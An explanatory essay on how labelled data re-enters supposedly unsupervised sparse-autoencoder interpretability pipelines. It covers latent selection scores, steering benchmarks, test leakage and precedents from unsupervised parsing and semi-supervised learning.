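# How labels re-enter unsupervised interpretability: choosing latents and tuning settings on labelled data

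## Where labels enter an unsupervised pipeline

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, most often a language model, in order to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each layer it holds a vector of a few thousand numbers for every token. Reading these vectors out is easy. Making sense of them is harder, because a single coordinate tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as a sum. The network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction $f_j$, and any one activation vector $x$ mixes only a few of them:

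$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j, \quad \text{with most } a_j = 0.$$

An SAE tries to recover this sum from the activations alone. Its encoder turns $x$ into a much longer vector $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

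$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity in $z$, with $\lambda$ setting the trade-off. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. A latent has an activation on every token and a direction, which is its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. It "fires" on a token when its activation there is above zero. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and the average number that fire on a token is the sparsity, or L0. Some designs control L0 more directly. A Top-k autoencoder, for example, keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest.

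Nothing in that loss refers to a concept or a correct answer, which is why people call the method unsupervised. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are not yet known. Someone still has to find which latent, if any, represents a concept such as baseball.

To train a probe proper, the researcher collects activations $h$ from examples labelled as having or lacking the concept, then fits a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier is usually linear, which means it learns a direction $w$ such that $\text{sigmoid}(h \cdot w)$ is close to the label. A difference-in-means direction needs no training, since $w$ is the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean of the negative ones. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares SAEs with supervised methods, uses both kinds of direction to detect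 concepts and to steer the model, which means changing its output by editing its activations. Detection computes $h \cdot w$, and steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha w$ for some strength $\alpha$. Steering with an SAE can work the same way, with a latent's decoder direction as $w$. Alternatively, the researcher can clamp the latent by encoding the activation, overwriting that latent's entry in $z$ with a constant, decoding the result, and usually adding back the part of the original activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

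### A refusal latent from start to finish

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a latent for refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and turned it up so that the model would decline more harmful requests. They describe steering with SAE latents as "an unsupervised approach" and say that, unlike steering vectors, it needs no labelled contrasting prompts. They also documented their steps in unusual detail, so a reader can see where labels come in. The list below follows their order and draws on other papers where those chose differently.

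1. Somebody has to choose a layer, a width and a sparsity. O'Brien and colleagues trained SAEs at every sixth layer and kept the one at layer 6 because its training loss was far lower, with 24,576 latents and $k = 32$. No labels there. (They did enrich the training text with conversations so that it would resemble their safety benchmarks, which is a choice made with the task in view, though not a use of labels.) The menu is long enough to tempt anyone: Korznikov and colleagues trained at five sparsity levels, from 80 to 320 active latents per token, and on more than one layer and model. Labels enter as soon as a task score decides among the options. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, picked the layer and token position for their difference-in-means refusal directions on a validation pool of prompts.

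2. Next comes the ranking of latents. O'Brien and colleagues took one refusal, to a request for a manual on making Molotov cocktails, and listed the 52 latents that fired on at least two of its tokens. They then clamped each of these to 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from the test set of WildGuard, a dataset that marks prompts as safe or unsafe. A classifier fine-tuned to recognise refusals did the counting. Latent 22373 came first, with refusals on 97% of unsafe prompts against about 58% for the unsteered model. The more usual route is a contrast set, two labelled groups of inputs on which the researcher compares each latent's activations. Joad and colleagues compare harmful prompts that the model refused with benign prompts that it answered. The labels can also be outcomes: *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), on models that control robots, splits the activations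 by how each episode ended.

3. Sign and threshold follow. Joad and colleagues keep only latents that fire more often on refused prompts, and of these the top ten, a number they settled by trying every value from 1 to 15 on validation data. Jørgensen and Hansen, who match latents to the tags that Stack Exchange users put on their posts, count a latent as present when it fires on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They try 19 cut-offs for that share and keep the one that agrees best with the tags.

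4. Steering needs a strength. O'Brien and colleagues chose clamp values of 10 and 12 after plotting refusal rates and benchmark accuracy across a range. Jørgensen and Hansen try 20 strengths for every latent separately. The robot study tries four, and states that strength was the only setting it tuned at evaluation time, which is a useful thing to know and easy to leave out.

5. Then a person, or a language model standing in for one, reads what the latent responds to and gives it a name. O'Brien and colleagues identified another latent, number 216, as "philosophy" by manual examination. The judgement that a latent looks like philosophy or refusal does the work of a label even when no dataset records it.

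6. Last, the researchers look at the scores and change the method. Jørgensen and Hansen are open about this: they set sensible starting values, inspected the results, adjusted two settings by hand to raise the steering score, and repeated. They did so on layer 32 and seven Stack Exchange forums, and left layer 17 and four other forums out of the tuning.

A pipeline can skip some of these steps. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers an image model by amplifying whichever latents the input itself activates, so it doesn't need a contrast set or a chosen latent. The amplification and the steering scale still have to be set.

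### How the selection scores work, and how they disagree

A text has many tokens, so the first job is to reduce a latent's activity on it to one number. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, take the maximum over all tokens. Joad and colleagues instead read a single token, the one just before the model's reply. Write $\bar{a}^+$ and $\bar{a}^-$ for the resulting means over the positive and negative examples, $s_+$ and $s_-$ for the standard deviations, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ for the number of examples. The plainest score is the mean activation difference, $\bar{a}^+ - \bar{a}^-$. Cohen's $d$ divides it by the pooled standard deviation:

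$$d = \frac{\bar{a}^+ - \bar{a}^-}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \frac{(n_+-1)s_+^2 + (n_--1)s_-^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}.$$

Ma and colleagues rank the whole dictionary by $d$ and keep the top 100. AUROC drops the sizes and uses only the order. It is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher activation than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(a^+ > a^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a^+ = a^-).$$

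F1 needs a threshold that turns activations into yes or no. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}.$$

This example uses three invented latents and a contrast set of five refused prompts and five answered ones. All three latents have zero activation on the answered prompts.

| Latent | Activations on the five refused prompts | Mean difference | Cohen's $d$ | AUROC | F1 (threshold 0) |
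|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 12, 0, 0, 0 | **4.8** | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.2 | **2.53** | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.26 | **1.00** | **1.00** |

Each latent ranks first on at least one score. A has the largest mean difference because it fires strongly on two prompts, though it misses three. C separates the groups perfectly, but its one large value increases the standard deviation and so lowers $d$. Raising the F1 threshold from 0 to 2 reduces C's F1 to 0.33 and puts B first. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes another score, from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, that divides the absolute mean difference by the sum of the two variances. It also favours B on the toy data. Multiplying a latent's activations by ten cuts this score to a tenth but leaves $d$ and AUROC unchanged.

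In the search by O'Brien and colleagues, latent 22373 produced the most refusals of unsafe prompts, but it also made the model refuse 65% of the safe ones. The runner-up, latent 20528, reached 84% on unsafe prompts and only 18% on safe ones. If they had ranked latents by the gap between the two rates, 20528 would have won by about 66 points to 32, and 22373 would have ranked below the unsteered model, whose gap was about 52. The choice of score can therefore change which latent is selected, and a researcher who tries several scores and reports the best result has used the labels more than the formula shows.

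Scores computed from activations are also a weak guide to steering, because they measure how a latent varies with the concept and give little information about the effect of editing it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo, Li and Chen picked that example after the fact, but across four pairs of model and SAE they also found that latents chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients had smaller effects on held-out prompts than latents chosen by the model's gradients. Ranking by steered behaviour, as in the Phi-3 study, avoids the problem but requires running the model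 on labelled prompts for every candidate.

### Test leakage and hidden supervision

Two different things can go wrong here, and people often run them together.

Test leakage means choosing and scoring on the same examples. O'Brien and colleagues picked their latent on a sample of the WildGuard test set and then reported results on the same test set, where refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 58% to 96% at a clamp value of 12. The best of 52 candidates on 250 prompts scores well partly by luck, so the reported figure is probably a little high, but a rise of 38 points is well beyond what sampling noise could produce. The latent also lowered the average success rate of attacks from 56% to 33% on Crescendo, a set of multi-turn attacks that was not used in the search they describe. Scoring on fresh data avoids leakage. Wu and colleagues split their instructions in half, choose the steering strength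 on one half and score on the other. Guo and colleagues select latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluate on another 1,755.

Hidden supervision is the use of labels, or of human judgements that work as labels, in a pipeline described as unsupervised. Testing on fresh data does not remove it. If the 250 prompts had come from WildGuard's training set instead, the test score would be valid, but the method would still have needed 250 labelled prompts to find its latent. Calling that method unsupervised is inaccurate and invites the wrong comparison. The Phi-3 study compared its method with a safety prompt and a technique that adjusts the model's attention, but not with a difference-in-means direction. Joad and colleagues compute each of their refusal directions from 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts, and use a validation pool to choose the settings. The supposedly unsupervised method therefore used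 about four times as many labelled prompts to pick a latent as the openly supervised one uses to compute a direction.

How well SAEs appear to perform can depend on how labels are used. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, SAEs fell behind supervised methods at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to select latents from the same public family of SAEs and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though they still fell short of plain prompting. Their result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because they also tuned the strength for each latent and kept only latents that passed a check for steering ability. But they call their pipeline supervised and held data out of the tuning, so they neither hide their use of labels nor leak test data. Scoring a probe on its own training examples leaks data even when the use of labels is disclosed, and the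 Phi-3 study has both faults.

Even when the test data are clean, there are three competing views of how to judge the use of labels. The first is that labels only locate and name a latent already learned in training, so the method remains unsupervised in the sense that matters. The second is that choosing a latent by a labelled score is a way of fitting to labels, so the latent should be compared with probes given the same examples. The third is that the judgment depends on the step, because a researcher can set sparsity and layer from the activations alone and use labels only for the steps that need them.

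## The case that choosing a latent is only looking it up

A sparse autoencoder has usually finished training before anyone uses labels with it. A researcher looking for a baseball latent can rank the dictionary by any score without changing a single column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The lookup view depends on this order of events. A probe's direction, by contrast, doesn't exist until someone fits it to examples.

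Public releases make the view more attractive. Google DeepMind (2024) said that Gemma Scope, its set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, has more than 400 autoencoders and more than 30 million latents in total, though it added that many probably overlap. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who built it, point to the high cost of training such a suite as a barrier for researchers outside industry. Once one team has trained the SAEs, researchers studying refusal and researchers studying baseball can use the same files. The search also seems to take very little information from the labels. Naming one latent out of 131,000 takes about 17 bits, whereas a probe has a few thousand numbers to set for every concept.

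Sharing a dictionary avoids training a new one for each concept, but if people use labels to find the latent, each new concept still needs its own labelled examples. Once those examples exist, computing a difference-in-means direction takes only two averages. Sharing therefore saves work mainly under two approaches, both of which people have tried: using one labelled collection that covers many concepts, or choosing latents without any concept labels.

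The lookup view can also explain SAEs' poor scores on steering benchmarks. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, gives each one a short automatic description. Wu and colleagues used such descriptions as the concepts in their benchmark, so a latent passed if text steered with it matched its description. A latent with a strong and consistent effect fails that test if its description is wrong. On the lookup view, the fault is then in the description, and the latent itself may still be fine.

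Early evidence supported blaming poor results on the choice of latents. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, edited a model on indirect object identification, a toy task in which the model works out which of two named people receives something. A heuristic for choosing among SAEs that needs little compute greatly improved on earlier results and made their latents match dictionaries built from supervised features. But the task is narrow and its relevant variables are known in advance, so the result is weak evidence about finding one concept among thousands.

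### Choosing by effect on the output

If good latents are going unused, a better selection method should raise the score even without concept labels. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* with an "output score", which measures whether turning a latent up makes the model produce the words that the latent's direction points towards.

They start with the logit lens, a technique that passes a vector through the model's final normalisation and output matrix to see which tokens it favours. Applied to a latent's decoder direction, it gives a list of the 20 most favoured tokens. They then run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent's activation raised by ten times the largest activation present. Among the 20 tokens they take the one that the steered model ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary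 has $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

On a neutral prompt the second term hardly matters, so one pass through the model is enough. The calculation uses the decoder, the model's output matrix and three words of text, but no examples of any concept.

Arad and colleagues found that latents that detect a word in the input were rarely the ones that put it in the output. Across 100 random latents per layer in two Gemma 2 models, output scores were near zero in the first half of the network and much higher in the last third. One latent at layer 8 fires reliably on the word "primary" but has an output score of 0.000005, and steering strongly with it makes the model repeat "school". A latent at layer 22, with "hair" and its variants at the top of its token list, has an output score of 0.81, and steering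 with it produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

Dropping every latent with an output score below 0.9 roughly doubled their measure of steering success. But that measure counts how often the 20 favoured tokens appear in the generated text, and the output score tests the same tokens, so the two agree partly by construction. Their run on Wu and colleagues' benchmark is a better test, because a language model judges the text against a separate description. The model gives separate scores from 0 to 2 for whether the concept is present, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

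| Method, on Gemma-2-9B (instruction-tuned) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, latents chosen by AUROC on labels (Wu and colleagues) | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
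| ReFT-r1, weakly supervised (Wu and colleagues) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA fine-tuning (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues overstate this result a little when they describe it as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. Measured against their own unfiltered run, filtering multiplies the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 came before any filtering, which they suggest may be due to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. They also took the supervised scores from the earlier benchmark without rerunning them, and if the new setup raises scores for SAEs, it may well raise them for LoRA too.

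The filter also changes which concepts the average includes. Removing a weak latent also removes the concept it was supposed to represent, whereas LoRA was evaluated on every concept. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose latent scores 0.00001 can usefully learn from the filter that the latent won't work, but they still have nothing to steer with.

The output score supports a modest version of the lookup argument. Dictionaries contain latents that steer much better than the average one, and the score identifies them without concept labels. But it doesn't show which of those latents is about baseball, so someone still has to read the token list or supply examples.

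### Matching latents to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen use a large number of examples. They study the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, with Gemma Scope dictionaries so sparse that only 10 or 11 of 131,000 latents fire on a typical token. The tags come from eleven forums, from cooking to law, so one labelled collection covers a great many concepts, and a shared dictionary should be useful in that situation. For most forums, the whole experiment takes no more than a day on a single machine.

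Every latent, with its cut-off on the share of tokens, becomes a detector for every tag. To score the match they use calibrated F1, a version of F1 that doesn't depend on how common the tag happens to be in the data. With TPR for the share of tagged posts that the latent catches, FNR for the share it misses and FPR for the share of untagged posts on which it wrongly fires,

$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{2\,\text{TPR} + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}}.$$

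Here $\pi_0$ is the frequency the researcher pretends the tag has. Jørgensen and Hansen set it to 0.001, so a false alarm rate weighs 999 times as much as a miss rate. Suppose one latent catches 60% of the baseball posts and fires on 0.1% of the others, while a second catches 90% and fires on 1%. With $\pi_0$ at one half, the first scores 0.75 and the second 0.94. At 0.001, the first scores 0.46 and the second 0.15. Jørgensen and Hansen chose such a low value because users forget tags more often than they add irrelevant ones. For example, a post about PhD applications may mention Europe in passing and carry no "Europe" tag. A low $\pi_0$ favours high cut-offs, which count only the posts where the topic keeps coming up.

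Jørgensen and Hansen then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, because calibrated F1 is very noisy for them, and latents that don't pass a threshold on the output score. They keep the top 50 of the remaining latent–tag pairs.

They then draw 20 general instructions for each pair and generate a steered response to each one at 20 different strengths, which gives 400 responses per pair. They choose the strength by cross-validation, picking the best value on three quarters of the instructions, scoring it on the remaining quarter, and rotating until each quarter has been held out. They repeat the whole procedure ten times with new splits. They follow the earlier benchmark for the judge and the harmonic mean.

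Their examples illustrate the scale. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, the model correctly translates "good evening" into French and then adds a warning about drinking responsibly, which scores 1.5. A "China" latent turns a question about visiting Montgomery, Alabama into a guide to Beijing, which scores zero because it fully expresses the concept but ignores the instruction. The judge is also sometimes wrong. With an "ornithology" latent turned up, the model wrote a life of Walt Disney as a small brown bird who grew up among finches, and the judge gave it zero for the concept.

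Jørgensen and Hansen plot their scores beside the earlier benchmark's. Several forums score about the same as LoRA, which gets about 0.6 out of 2 in the table above, and prompting still scores clearly higher.

The steering result supports the lookup view mainly because the latents were selected and tested in such different ways. They were selected for firing on tagged forum posts, whereas the steering test uses unrelated instructions and checks an effect on the output that calibrated F1 never measured. Performance fell only modestly when Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output-score filter, so the filter doesn't explain most of the result. If a latent fit the tags only by coincidence, there would be no reason to expect it to make the model write about China. The result is hard to square with evidence from Guo and colleagues that activation scores predict steering poorly, but a demanding match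 to a broad topic may be a better predictor than the average activation score.

They also compared the latents their pipeline had selected with randomly chosen ones, using the original Neuronpedia descriptions for both. The selected latents still steered better, so bad descriptions can't entirely explain the low scores in the earlier benchmark, and some of those latents were probably just weak.

### Where the comparison with LoRA is weak

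Jørgensen and Hansen choose the tags as well as the latents. A tag with no good latent never reaches the top 50, so the steering score leaves out the failed lookups. They acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that reconstruction loss favours frequent topics, so requiring 50 posts may remove tags that the dictionary was unlikely to have learned. Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first and then used labels to choose the latent by AUROC, which gained nothing, as the table shows (0.186 against 0.191 at layer 20). The freedom to pick the tags is one possible explanation for the gap between the two studies, and I expect it accounts for much of it, but they also differ in dictionary, score and concepts.

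Another problem is that the LoRA and difference-in-means scores come from the earlier benchmark, which used different concepts and layers. Nobody trained either method on these tags. Jørgensen and Hansen did rerun prompting on the tags, and prompting improved too. They suggest that the model understands simple labels better, which is plausible, since "China" is an easier request than most automatic descriptions. If easier concepts help prompting, they would presumably help LoRA too.

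Jørgensen and Hansen have a partial answer. The gap between latents and prompts mostly closes when only the concept rating is counted, and that is the only one of the three ratings that depends on the tag. This is fair evidence that the tags fit. But the concept rating has a maximum of 2, so easy tags leave less room for a gap, and they tuned $\pi_0$ and the 50-post minimum by hand to raise that same rating.

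Leaving layer 17 and four forums out of that tuning was a good safeguard for the settings, but it doesn't reduce the labels needed, because the pipeline still picks its latents on each new forum using that forum's own tags. The result is also limited, since Jørgensen and Hansen report in the appendix that they did not manage to steer well with Llama-3.1-8B and a different public set of SAEs.

The missing experiment would fix the list of tags in advance and score every tag, including those for which the dictionary has no suitable latent. It would also compute a difference-in-means direction from the same posts and test it at the same 20 strengths with the same judge.

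*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison, on other tasks. It tests four ways of choosing latents from contrast sets against a difference-in-means vector and a probe trained on the same activations. On Llama-2-7B the SAE methods mostly do better. Choosing latents by mean difference steers sentiment successfully 59.7% of the time, with some loss of fluency, compared with 45.0% for difference-in-means and 47.6% for the probe. On Gemma-2-2B the advantage shrinks to a few points, and on a task about conflicting knowledge, difference-in-means beats all four.

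That favours SAEs more than it favours the lookup view. Liu and colleagues steer with a sum of 100 to 1,500 latents, each weighted by its mean activation on the labelled examples. A weighted sum of hundreds of directions looks a lot like a fitted direction. They also replaced the lower half of a top-100 list with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, 32 times, and some of the resulting lists steered better than the original. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE breaks one concept into several similar latents, some with high scores and some with low ones. A concept split this way has no single correct latent to look up.

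### Whether a labelled test is fair to an unsupervised method

Some defenders of SAEs reject these comparisons altogether. If a researcher starts with a well-defined human concept and clean examples of it, a linear probe is close to the ideal tool, because it searches directly for the direction that best separates those examples. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its latents hold less information than the activations. It is therefore unsurprising when a classifier built on a few latents does worse than a probe.

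A deeper worry is that the test measures the benchmark's concept rather than the model's. Suppose a benchmark defines harmful intent slightly differently from how the model represents it, but the two versions agree on nearly every example. The probe will learn the benchmark's version. An SAE latent that captured the model's version would score a few points lower, even though it would better predict what the model will do.

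This explains why SAEs might lose, but it doesn't change the score for anyone who needs a detector of harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. A method tested on a labelled benchmark has to be scored as a method that uses labels, whether it does well or badly. If scoring near LoRA counts in favour of SAEs, losing to difference-in-means counts against them. People who think the test is meaningless therefore can't cite Arad and colleagues or Jørgensen and Hansen as evidence for SAEs.

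*Position* (2025) offers a more consistent defence by separating tasks that act on a known concept from tasks that aim to discover an unknown one. It accepts that SAEs may be worse at the first kind and recommends them for the second, such as finding an unsuspected feature of patients' data that predicts a health outcome. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares latents across the responses of different models and finds that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous requests more often than nine other models do. Nobody had to propose "clarifies ambiguities" in advance. The comparison does use a label, the name of the model behind each response, but that label comes with the data and is unrelated to the concept. The paper also reports that the SAE method uncovered bigger differences than language models given the same task, at between a half and an eighth of the cost.

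I think this is where the lookup view is at its strongest, because here the dictionary supplies something that the labels did not contain.

 

Once the concept has been found, though, anyone can label examples of it and train a probe. A test on the model's own behaviour, such as predicting from the first half of a prompt whether the model will refuse, would partly answer the fairness complaint, because the correct answers would come from that behaviour rather than from a human definition. Joad and colleagues' contrast set, built from what the model refused and what it answered, already does some of this. But a probe can learn from the same refusals, so even there the latent needs to be compared with a supervised probe trained on the same examples.

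## The case that choosing with labels is training with labels

The demand for a probe trained on the same examples follows from a definition of learning. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) defines a learning algorithm as anything that takes labelled data, plus some randomness, and returns a function that predicts labels for new inputs. The architecture, the settings and the wording of a prompt are all part of the algorithm. Because the definition depends only on the algorithm's inputs and output, a system can learn from labels without changing any of its weights.

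A probe fits this definition, and so does a search over latents. Write $L$ for the labelled examples, $h$ for an activation vector and $z_j(h)$ for the activation of latent $j$:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{probe}}(L) = \big(h \mapsto w_L \cdot h\big), \qquad \mathcal{A}_{\text{search}}(L) = \big(h \mapsto z_{j(L)}(h)\big), \quad j(L) = \arg\max_j \text{AUROC}_j(L).$$

If a researcher replaces the baseball examples in $L$ with cricket examples, the probe procedure returns a different direction and the search returns a different latent. Proponents of the lookup view are right that the dictionary hasn't changed, but researchers detect a concept with the one latent they chose using the labels, not with the whole dictionary.

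For a fair comparison, the supervised baseline should get every labelled example that the pipeline used at any stage. Perez and colleagues make this point about methods that train on a few examples and tune on many. Someone who has the tuning examples could have trained on them, so these methods should be compared with a supervised learner given all $|D_{\text{train}}| + |D_{\text{val}}|$ examples. If a pipeline trains its SAE without labels and then uses 250 labelled prompts to pick a latent, the supervised baseline should get 250 labelled examples.

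One objection, which may well be right, is that picking from a fixed list can extract much less information from the labels than fitting a direction can. If so, picking from a list should do relatively well when labels are scarce. Comparing the two methods with the same number of labels would test this.

Deciding how far back to count is harder. Designers of SAEs learned from earlier experiments, some of which used labels, and the default settings of a probe also came from earlier work. Perez and colleagues count every example that helped to decide any aspect of a method, and they warn against borrowing settings that others tuned on the same benchmark. Nobody could trace all of that for a public dictionary. A workable compromise for SAEs is to count only the labels that a user would need again for each new concept. This would include 250 refusal prompts, which are useful only for refusal,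 but not the labels that helped to design the dictionary, since every later concept benefits from those.

### The precedent in unsupervised parsing

Parsing researchers had this argument several years before SAEs became popular. A constituency parser divides a sentence into nested phrases, so that in "the old dog barked" the first three words form a unit. Several groups had trained neural networks to find such phrases without showing them any human-drawn trees. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) pointed out that many of these groups had still tuned their models, or decided when to stop training them, by scoring their output against human-drawn trees for 1,700 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

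Shi and colleagues tested four of these parsers. PRPN and ON-LSTM are language models whose internal values indicate where phrases begin and end. DIORA learns to represent stretches of text by reconstructing words, and Compound PCFG is a neural version of a probabilistic grammar. Shi and colleagues tuned each parser with 0, 15, 55 or 1,700 parsed sentences. With no parsed sentences, they chose settings by a measure that needs no trees, such as how well the model predicts text. For comparison, they trained an existing supervised parser on the same sentences, holding some back to tune it (5 of the 15, 5 of the 55 and 100 of the 1,700). The scores are F1 out of 100 and measure how closely the predicted phrases match those marked by humans in a separate test set.

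| Parser | 0 labels | 15 | 55 | 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN, tuned | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| DIORA, tuned | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Compound PCFG, tuned | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| ON-LSTM, tuned | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| Few-shot supervised | – | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Few-shot with augmentation | – | 52.5 | 58.5 | 82.6 |
| Few-shot with augmentation and self-training | – | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

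Using 15 labelled sentences to choose which trained version to keep raised ON-LSTM's score from 39.0 to 51.5, even though its training objective still involved no trees. Without labels, ON-LSTM is the worst of the four models and DIORA the best, but with the 15 labelled sentences ON-LSTM comes first. Anyone who read the tuned scores as a measure of what these models learn without supervision would have chosen the wrong model as best. The other models gained much less, with PRPN improving by about two points, DIORA by about one and Compound PCFG not at all.

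The 15-label column also contains evidence for the other side. Plain few-shot training reached only 42.1, behind three of the four tuned parsers, and Shi and colleagues report that tuning has the advantage below about 15 examples. The supervised parser was ahead by four points at 55 labels and by 29 at 1,700, because training kept improving with more labels while tuning had made nearly all its gains by 15. If SAEs behave the same way, searching a dictionary could make sense with a dozen labels, but a thousand would be better used for training.

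With two additions, the supervised parser needs fewer labels to overtake the tuned unsupervised parsers. The first, augmentation, swaps phrases between parsed sentences to create new ones, up to 10,000 in all, and it put the supervised parser slightly ahead at 15 labels. The second, self-training, trains the parser on its own parses of unparsed sentences. Self-training needs no extra labels and helps unsupervised parsers too, so the last row of the table has an advantage that the tuned parsers lack. Shi and colleagues checked this on another part of the corpus by giving both sides five rounds of self-training after 15 labels. The supervised parser with augmentation still led, with 56.6 against 52.1 for ON-LSTM.

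Shi and colleagues also found that vocabulary size, which few people had thought of as a setting, affected every model they tested. Compound PCFG scored far below its published result in their tests, and the only major difference was that they kept all 35,000 words while its developers had kept the 10,000 most frequent. A researcher's list of tuned settings can therefore leave out one that matters.

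Shi and colleagues proposed two protocols and suggested keeping their results separate. In the first, researchers choose settings by criteria that use no labels. In the second, they use as few labels as possible and compare the result with a supervised parser trained on exactly those labels. Shi and colleagues also conceded that an unsupervised parser may find good phrases that break the human annotators' conventions. Defenders of SAEs make a similar complaint about benchmark concepts. The complaint is weaker for a tuned parser, because tuning against human trees already favours versions that follow those conventions.

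### Validation sets that were larger than the training sets

A similar problem had come up in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Researchers usually simulated a shortage of labels by discarding most of the training labels from a fully labelled dataset. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, noticed that these researchers often kept the validation labels. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, many papers trained on 1,000 labels and tuned on about 7,000, although anyone who really had those 7,000 labels would train on them.

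A smaller validation set would have been more realistic but much noisier. Oliver and colleagues estimate how much noisier with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average over $n$ independent examples is likely to fall from its true value. For a measured error rate $\bar{V}$ and a tolerance $p$,

$$P\big(|\bar{V} - \mathbb{E}[\bar{V}]| < p\big) > 1 - 2e^{-2np^2}.$$

Setting the right side to 0.95 and $p$ to one percentage point gives $n = \ln 40 / (2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,400 examples. The methods Oliver and colleagues compared often differed by a point or less. The bound overstates how many examples are needed to compare two methods on the same data, since the methods tend to fail on the same examples, so they also measured the differences directly. With 100 validation examples, a tenth the size of the training set, they still could not tell the methods apart.

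Oliver and colleagues tuned their supervised baseline as carefully as the semi-supervised methods, with 1,000 rounds of automatic tuning for each. Earlier work on one semi-supervised method, the Π-Model, had reported a fall in error from 34.85% to 12.36% on a standard image dataset with 4,000 labels. Oliver and colleagues found a fall from 20.26% to 16.37%. They used a different network, so fairer tuning doesn't explain all of the difference, but much of the original 22-point gain seems to have depended on a weak baseline. They tuned on the standard large validation sets, a practice they criticise in the same paper.

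Perez and colleagues applied the argument to language models that answer from a few examples in the prompt. These models are sensitive to the prompt's wording, which researchers had been choosing with large labelled sets. Perez and colleagues tested what happens when the same five labelled examples are used both in the prompt and to choose its wording. They used 41 kinds of factual question, about 12 candidate prompts for each, and nine models with between 82 million and 175 billion parameters. Prompts chosen by cross-validation on five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, and recovered only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly improve the results. The best prompt was identified by its accuracy on the test questions, so part of its lead is probably test leakage. The average prompt's score doesn't have this problem,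 and the chosen prompts barely beat it.

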